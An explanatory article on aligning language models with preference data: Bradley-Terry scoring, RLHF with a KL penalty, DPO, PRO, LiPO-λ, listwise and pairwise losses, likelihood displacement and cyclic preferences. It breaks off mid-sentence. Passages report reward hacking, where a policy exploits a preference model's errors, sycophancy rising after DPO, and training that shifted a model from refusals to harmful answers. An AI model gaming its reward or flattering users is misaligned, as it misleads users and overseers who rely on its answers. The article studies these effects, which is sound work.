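# Ranking-based preference optimisation and grounded preference models for aligning language models

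## How comparisons of answers train a language model

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of its possible answers is better. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, but a likely continuation of a question is not always a helpful answer. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to change the model's weights. Ranking-based objectives, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), calculate the language model's loss directly from the rankings. Other methods first train a second model to score answers, and a grounded preference model is a scoring model that also reads the document an answer should be based on. Both approaches draw on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry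 published in 1952.

### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

In the first stage of training, people write ideal answers. But an open question may have many acceptable answers, and a rater who could not write a good one can often still tell which of two is safer or more accurate. Zhao (2026) makes this case for comparisons in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and also argues against scores because a rater may confidently pick the better of two answers without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

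Comparing two answers is easy, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison may hide how strong a preference is. A rater who finds one answer slightly tidier records the same choice as a rater who finds the other answer dangerous.

A preference pair usually contains a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). It does not record the rater's reasons. Zhao gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution, how much they minded the length, or which of two longer answers they would have picked. A model trained on such pairs has to infer these preferences from many other examples.

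The choice of rejected answers matters as much as the labels. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model learns coarse lessons about format or refusal and very little about subtle factual errors. But when the two answers in a pair are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive to collect.

A pair does not need a human rater either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model family. For 125,000 of them, the developers took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, so model size determined the label. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another 125,000 pairs. But the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage, and training on the size-based pairs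 alone produced more of it than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

In grounded data, the two items being compared may differ in something other than the answer. *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares triplets of document, conversation and response, so the rejected item can be a good answer paired with the wrong question.

### From pairs to scores

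The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between a mark and a number. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first answer has a score of 2 and the second a score of 1, a difference of 1. Then $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the rater picks the first answer about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

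Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a preference model (many papers call it a reward model) to estimate them. This is typically a transformer whose final layer puts out a single number where a language model would put out a next word. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

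For a single pair, the loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the winner one point above the loser, 0.05 when it scores the winner three points above, and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely gets right. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Zhao states that, in general, adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is good in absolute terms, and scores for different prompts are not comparable. A sensible test of a preference model measures how often it picks the winner in pairs it was not trained on, and also examines what happens when another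 model is trained against it.

The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how raters behave. Their labels reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions, differences in expertise and disagreement about values, but the model represents all of this with one score per answer and one curve that converts score differences into probabilities. It is still used because it gives a simple training loss.

### The standard pipeline

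Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference model in a three-stage process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and raters preferred the resulting models to much larger base models given only a prompt.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the pre-trained model on demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers, until it follows instructions reasonably well. They then keep a frozen copy as the reference model and continue training the other version, which is called the policy.

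In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt in a large set. People compare the answers, and developers use the loss above to fit a preference model to these comparisons.

In the third stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). It raises the probability of the words in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for answers that scored worse, and it clips each update so that one batch cannot move the policy very far. The quantity it tries to maximise is

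$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The first term is the preference model's score. The second penalises departures from the reference model. Its average over the policy's answers is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so it is called the KL penalty. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 points of score.

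The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is weak, and a modest difference in score can make one answer nearly certain. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with scores of 2 and 1. The optimal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

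The preference model is only reliable near the kind of answers it learned from. Far from them its scores are extrapolation, and a policy trained to score well will drift towards whatever the preference model overrates. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to fluent language and to answers that the preference model can score reliably, but it does not correct the scores themselves. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies exploit weaknesses in the preference model more often, particularly when the preference model is smaller than the policy.

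Compared with fine-tuning alone, the pipeline also adds a second model to train and a long loop of generating and scoring answers. Preference training can lower performance on unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, mixing some pre-training updates back in reduced this loss after PPO without lowering raters' preference for the answers. Developers seldom run the three stages just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which they keep revising the preference data, the preference model and the test prompts.

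### Faithful answers and true answers

So far, the judge has seen only a prompt and some answers. Many systems give the language model more than a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents or passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes its answer. The documents or passages that an answer should be based on are called its source. As Naseem and colleagues point out, giving the model the source does not guarantee that the model will keep to it.

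An answer is faithful if the source supports what it says, and factual if what it says is true. Suppose a museum's web page gives the closing time as six o'clock, but the museum started closing at five last month. If a visitor asks when it closes and a model with that page as its source replies "six", the answer is faithful but not factual. If the model replied "five" from memory, the answer would be true but unfaithful, because the page doesn't support it.

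Training for faithfulness therefore carries any error in the source into the answer. Faithfulness is still often a more practical target than factuality, because a judge can check it by comparing the answer with the source, whereas checking factuality may require evidence that nobody has retrieved. Without the source, even a careful rater can only judge whether the answer sounds right.

### What the judge sees, and how the verdict is used

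Preference training involves two decisions that are often discussed as one. The first is whether the judge, human or model, sees only the question and answer or also the source. The second is how to use the judge's verdicts to train the policy. A ranking loss, such as the one in DPO, compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to the better and worse answers. A learned score comes from a preference model fitted to comparisons, and reinforcement learning then maximises it. A direct check judges each answer on its own.

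The best-known direct checks are verifiable rewards. Training with them keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the preference model with a verification function (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The function might test whether the final number in a solution matches the known result, or whether a program passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) favours such rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time and takes very little compute, while a learned preference model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be verified this way.

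Whether a source supports an answer is an intermediate case. No simple program can decide it, but a model called a checker can try to decide whether a source supports or contradicts a statement. A support reward is a training reward computed from the checker's verdict; binary retrieval-augmented reward is one example. The checker is itself a trained model and makes mistakes, so "direct" here means only that the verdict doesn't involve comparing answers.

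| What the judge sees | Ranking loss on the policy | Learned score | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without its source | DPO on ordinary chat pairs | PPO with OA-RM, a preference model for general helpfulness | Verifiable reward, such as matching a known result in mathematics |
| Answer with its source | DPO on medical reports, with an image as the source | PPO with IBM's grounded preference model | PPO with WeCheck, a checker |

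Three of the six cells come from one set of experiments. Naseem and colleagues trained the policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with PPO against OA-RM, WeCheck and their own grounded preference model in turn. All three reward models started from the same pre-trained network, so the runs differ in what the reward model learned to judge, while the policy and the algorithm stay the same.

The medical paper fits this group less well because its source is an image rather than a document. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) applies DPO to reports that a model writes from medical images. It argues that earlier medical uses of DPO worked mainly on the text and did little to tie the wording to the image. The same problem can occur outside medicine when the policy has access to a source but the preference signal barely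 depends on it.

Technical reports of open models from 2026 describe preference training used alongside verifiable rewards, and often after them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses verifiable rewards across 21 task environments in its primary stage, with a preference model in use throughout and a separate RLHF stage near the end. *Ministral 3* (2026) finishes its reasoning models with an online form of DPO, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional preference model, which outputs a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself evaluates answers using written rubrics.

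## Training directly on rankings

DPO fits a policy's probabilities directly to the comparisons, without the standard pipeline's separate preference model or reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is possible because those probabilities already imply a score for every answer.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. With $Z(x)$ as the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, this is

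$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every answer the model could possibly give, which makes it far too expensive to compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues left it unevaluated and solved the equation for the score instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

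$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The logarithm in the first term is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

In the earlier example, two equally likely answers have scores of 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives them 73% and 27% of the time, so their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. $Z$ is about 5.05, and its logarithm is 1.62. Adding 1.62 to each log-ratio gives back the scores, but even without it the log-ratios differ by 1, just as the scores do.

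That difference is all the Bradley-Terry model uses. Both answers in an ordinary preference pair share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. (Some grounded datasets pair items with different prompts, and there the two terms do not cancel.) Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimal policy turns the preference model's loss into the DPO loss:

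$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this substitution does not narrow the range of preferences the method can express. Two score functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy, and every set of score functions that differ only in this way includes one that is a log-ratio. However, DPO still relies on the pipeline's assumption that the Bradley-Terry model describes raters, so if the model describes them badly, the error also affects DPO.

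Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has given the chosen answer a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer a log-ratio of −1. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical and the margin was zero. Reducing the loss to 0.05 would take a margin of 3, which requires log-ratios 30 apart. In an answer of several hundred tokens, small changes at each token can add up to a gap of that size.

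Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.50 at the start, 0.43 in the worked pair and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so well-separated pairs have little effect on the update, as in preference model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

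DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it needs no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, and it matched or improved answer quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Where possible, they used the fine-tuned model that had written the answers as the reference model. When that model was unavailable, as with many public datasets, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the model that had written them.

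### From pairs to lists

Because reading a long prompt takes time, it is efficient to have each rater rank several answers to it. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that developers usually then split the ranking into pairs. The InstructGPT team used every possible pair from each ranking. Many academic studies instead score several answers with a preference model and keep only the best and the worst. Four ranked answers give six pairs under the first approach and one under the second.

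The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best answer from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on. For $K$ answers in ranked order with scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the top answer from all three is $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) \approx 0.665$. The chance of then picking the middle answer over the last is $e/(e + 1) \approx 0.731$. The full ranking has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49$, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 0.72.

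With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. DPO extends directly to longer rankings, because adding the same prompt term to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same amount, which cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues gave this list version of DPO but ran no experiments with it.

### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, built PRO on the same product of choices. Where DPO scores an answer by its log-ratio, PRO uses the average log-probability of its tokens:

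$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps a long answer from scoring low just because it has more tokens. PRO has no reference model, so its ranking loss doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. PRO instead adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the top-ranked answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Song and colleagues weighted this term by $0.05(l-1)^2$ for a list of length $l$, or 0.05 for pairs, 0.2 for lists of three and 0.8 for lists of five.

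A plain list loss treats every lower-ranked answer as equally wrong. If a preference model has scored the answers, PRO can scale each comparison by the gap between the scores, which reduces the penalty on an answer that scored nearly as high as the one above it.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a collection of human-labelled pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then added a third answer to each pair, from Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT. One preference model ranked the lists of three and a different one scored the trained policies, so no model scored a policy trained on its own rankings. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

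| Training lists | Fine-tuning on the top answer | RLHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 48.93 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | 57.66 | 57.28 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer | 63.83 | 58.65 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest on the original pairs and on the ChatGPT lists, while DPO was slightly ahead on the Alpaca lists. But much of the improvement down the table came from the added answers. Adding ChatGPT's answers raised plain fine-tuning's score by 15 points, and PRO's ranking loss added about 4 more. PRO scored nearly as high as ChatGPT (68.48), which wrote many of PRO's best training examples.

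Song and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see what each contributes. When they kept only the comparison of the top answer with all the others, the score fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists, so the order of the lower answers added very little. The supervised term mattered more for the quality of the text. Without it, overlap with reference answers (the BLEU score) dropped from 21.54 to 9.85 on the original pairs. Removing both the supervised term and the scaling by score gaps lowered the average score on the Alpaca lists from 58.72 to 32.33.

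They also tried lists of up to five answers. Adding more answers from ChatGPT kept improving the results, but adding more from Alpaca soon stopped helping. Variety had some value of its own. In lists of four, adding one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

Song and colleagues trained PRO on the original pairs and compared its answers with the dataset's preferred answers. GPT-4 favoured PRO in 55% of cases and the dataset in 41%, but human raters called 56% of the comparisons a tie and split the rest almost evenly, 22.5% to 21.25%.

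### Using the size of the gaps

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) connects these methods to learning-to-rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. It treats the prompt as the search query and the answers as the documents. DPO then corresponds to a well-known pairwise ranking loss, and PRO to a listwise one called ListMLE.

The comparison brings out a weakness that these losses share. Suppose a preference model has given three answers quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss based only on the order treats the two lists alike, although the second one is close to a three-way tie. Liu and colleagues' method, LiPO-λ, therefore applies the DPO loss to every pair in a list but multiplies each pair by a weight:

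$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ is an answer's quality label and $\tau$ is its position when the policy's current scores order the list. The first factor gives more weight to pairs whose quality differs widely. For pairs in the same two positions, one labelled 0.99 and 0.50 counts about 58 times as much as one labelled 0.51 and 0.50. The second factor gives more weight to the top of the list. Two answers in positions 1 and 2 count about 21 times as much as two equally different answers in positions 7 and 8.

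Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model separately with DPO, ListMLE and LiPO-λ, using eight answers per prompt that an 11-billion-parameter model had compared in pairs. PaLM 2 then judged each trained model's answers against those in the fine-tuning data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate was 67.1% for both DPO and ListMLE and 68.3% for LiPO-λ. On the helpfulness part of the dialogue data that PRO used, it was 44.8% for DPO, 43.3% for ListMLE and 47.9% for LiPO-λ. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of the three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for ListMLE, but the average quality ratings were much closer, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for ListMLE. When the trained model had 11 billion parameters, LiPO-λ still had the highest win rate under the PaLM 2 judge, by 1.4 points over DPO and 1.8 over ListMLE on the summaries,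 and by about one point over each on the dialogue data.

Liu and colleagues label the ListMLE runs as PRO, but those runs scored answers by their log-ratios, whereas the original PRO uses average log-probabilities and a supervised term. The result is therefore evidence about the listwise loss and doesn't test the complete PRO method. It does suggest that longer lists are of limited use if the loss uses only the order of the answers. Most of the methods gained something from lists of more than two answers, but only LiPO-λ kept gaining reliably as the lists grew.

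Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on a ranking measure itself, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which search engineers use to grade an ordering. Each answer contributes a gain that depends on its quality, and the gain counts for less the lower the answer is ranked. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. For three answers with quality labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, the correct order scores 1, swapping the top two gives 0.83, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.96.

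NDCG cannot be used directly as a training loss. A small change in a score usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and the measure jumps when two answers trade places. An earlier version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), addresses this by replacing the hard sorting step with a table of approximate probabilities that each answer belongs in each position. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores.

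Zhao, Wang and Yin assembled lists of eight answers per prompt and trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on them. They report that their method beat existing pairwise and listwise losses, including on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a strong model judges answers to general instructions. When they built pairs for DPO from a list, pairing the top answer with all the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst one. Adding the remaining pairs brought no significant further gain. In PRO's experiments, too, most of the benefit came from comparing the best answer with the rest.

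Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization can train on feedback in which a rater picks one favourite out of several answers or, for example, ranks the top three and ignores the others. It takes one of the models economists have long used for such choices, replaces its scores with DPO's log-ratios, and maximises the probability of the choices raters made. The Bradley-Terry model with two answers gives DPO. The multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets, gives one loss for a single favourite and another for a partial ranking.

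Their other example, a Mallows model, assumes that raters' rankings become rarer the further they are from one central ranking. Its loss for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This loss levels off as a pair becomes more badly misordered, whereas DPO's keeps growing, so a single extreme pair can affect the policy less. Tang and Feng report that their framework consistently outperformed competing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and that the Mallows version did well on both pairs and longer rankings.

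| Method | Score for an answer | What the loss compares | Uses the size of quality gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio to the reference model | The chosen and the rejected answer | No |
| PRO | Average log-probability per token | Each answer with all those ranked below it | Optional |
| LiPO-λ | Log-ratio to the reference model | All pairs, with weights | Yes |
| Permutative Preference Alignment | Log-ratio to the reference model | The whole order, through a smoothed NDCG | Yes |
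| Ranked Choice Preference Optimization | Log-ratio to the reference model, by default | A favourite or a partial ranking with the rest | No |

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats the old ones, but these papers tend to differ from one another in data, tuning and starting model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses under one procedure. In the main comparison, every run for a given model started from the same fine-tuned version and used the same fixed preference pairs. Each loss also got the same search over learning rates and a comparable search over $\beta$.

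ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage and left out $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages and added $\beta$ to fit both methods to this procedure. Separating the stages without adding $\beta$ raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. The original gap between ORPO and DPO had come more from the training procedure than from the loss.

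The eight losses differ in how they score an answer and in whether they are pairwise or pointwise. Some use the answer's log-ratio to the reference model as the score, while ORPO and ASFT use its log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A pairwise loss such as DPO depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss separately raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score.

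With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and the four pointwise losses won between 13.5% and 17.3%. A permutation test gave $p = 0.014$, because pairwise against pointwise separated the results more cleanly than any of the other 69 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. The results split the same way with Mistral 7B. The choice of score made no consistent difference, and ORPO, which uses log-odds, did about as well as DPO, which uses log-ratios.

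The split did not appear clearly with a smaller model or on an easier task. Llama 3.2 3B gave mixed results on the same data. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates above 90%, and a pointwise loss had the highest, at 92.6%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the difference to how the losses treat the average score of all the answers to a prompt. Suppose the chosen answer has a score of 5 and the rejected answer 3. The pairwise logistic loss is 0.13, because the gap is 2. The pointwise loss in ASFT is about 3.06, nearly all of it because the rejected answer's score is above zero. If training shifts the scores to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays the same, while the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. A pointwise loss therefore uses part of the model's capacity to move scores that were already in the right order. They hypothesise that this hurts most on tasks of medium difficulty,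 because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either loss to work well.

Further experiments on toy problems and real data supported this account, but it is still a hypothesis. The comparison covers only fixed datasets, and its main results on following instructions depend on GPT models as judges. Liu and colleagues had also found that pointwise losses performed much worse, using a different model and different data, which makes the finding more credible. Using a pairwise loss and tuning it carefully appear to matter more than the choice of pairwise loss.

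### Whether the policy learns the ranking

A natural test of these methods is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the trained policy assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) was an early paper to argue that these methods do poorly on this test.

This can happen because the DPO loss measures change from the reference model, which may start with the order badly wrong. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50. With the log-ratios from the worked pair, +2 and −1, the policy's log-probabilities are −58 and −51. The margin is positive and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, yet the policy is still about 1,100 times as likely to give the rejected answer. To reverse the order, the chosen answer's log-ratio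 would have to exceed the rejected answer's by more than 10, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a loss below 0.31. Training may stop well before that, especially because the updates shrink as the margin grows.

Such pairs may be common. Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, so when a rater prefers a thorough answer to a brief one, the reference model will often give the brief one a much higher probability. PRO avoids this problem by averaging over tokens and comparing the policy's probabilities directly.

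Later work has tried to improve ranking accuracy by changing the loss. Zhao, Wang and Yin report in the 2025 version of their paper that losses based on NDCG raise it more effectively than losses based on the Bradley-Terry model. However, ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of the answers the policy writes, which are what users see. A policy can write better answers than before while still ordering many of the dataset's pairs wrongly.

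### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss does not require the chosen answer's probability to rise. In the worked pair, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.55, but the chosen answer would be only 5% as likely as it was before training, and the rejected answer's probability would have fallen by a larger factor.

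*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, any probability that the two answers in a pair lose between them must go to answers outside the pair, which no rater has judged. Sometimes these are harmless rewordings, but the paper also found cases where they had the opposite meaning. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

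The paper attributes displacement to pairs whose two answers have similar embeddings, the internal vectors with which the model represents them. Suppose both answers to a dangerous request are refusals and one is slightly more polite. The model represents them similarly, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures this similarity, identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Filtering them out before training reduced the damage. However, a developer may lose pairs with fine distinctions, which are often the ones that needed a rater's judgement.

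Other losses offer some protection against displacement. PRO's supervised term directly raises the probability of the top-ranked answer, and pointwise losses penalise a fall in the chosen answer's score. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pairwise losses have an advantage because they do not try to control the overall level of the scores, but this also allows the scores of both answers to fall together. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence of success. Developers also need to track the chosen answers' probabilities and test what the policy writes, especially where the alternative to a refusal is a harmful answer.

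### Preferences that no single score can represent

All the losses described so far, whether for pairs or lists, assume that each answer has one score. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit is three equal scores, which predict an even split on each pair, although the raters divided two to one.

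Here each rater has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. It can easily go unseen in training data, because a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle, and neither can a single ranking of a list, which orders the responses from best to worst.

Preferences can also be partly cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) divides preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so that A leads C by 2 in the linear part. Then add a cyclic part that strengthens A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. If that amount is 3, C leads A by 1 and the preferences form a cycle. If it is 1, A still leads C by 1 and the order A, B, C holds. In that case, a preference model with one score per answer can get every comparison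 in the right direction but still misjudge how strong the preferences are.

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced, replaces the single score with a vector. (It has nothing to do with grounded preference models, despite the shared initials.) In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the score for preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends on the angle between them:

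$$s(y_i, y_j) = \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \mathbf{v}_j = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. If A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart on a circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, which the logistic curve turns into a preference of about 70%. The full model uses several circles, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the model learns to weight each one based on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is the one-dimensional special case. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the vector model on cyclic preferences, with Gemma-2B-it as the base, and found that it captured patterns the ordinary preference model could not.

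Training a policy against such a model requires a different goal, since a cycle has no best answer. The comparisons define a game between two policies, in which each policy's goal is to produce answers that beat the other's. Rafailov and colleagues mention the standard solution from earlier research, a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle above, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. General Preference Optimization, the training method that accompanies the General Preference Model, searches for such a policy over repeated rounds. A successor, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), separates the part of people's preferences that forms a consistent order from the part that forms cycles.

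## How ranking-based training copes with wrong labels and new prompts

Ranking-based losses treat every comparison as correct, although raters make mistakes, disagree and guess. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset used in PRO's experiments, are wrong. DPO can still learn from such data if the errors are random, because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it.

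### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a fault in data collection then swaps 20% of the labels at random. A wins a recorded comparison when the rater preferred A and the label stayed the same ($0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$), or when the rater preferred B and the fault swapped the label ($0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$), so A's observed share is 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 90% corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and a share of 74% to a gap of 1.05. The swaps cut the gap by about half, but A still scores higher than B.

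For a true share $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the observed share is

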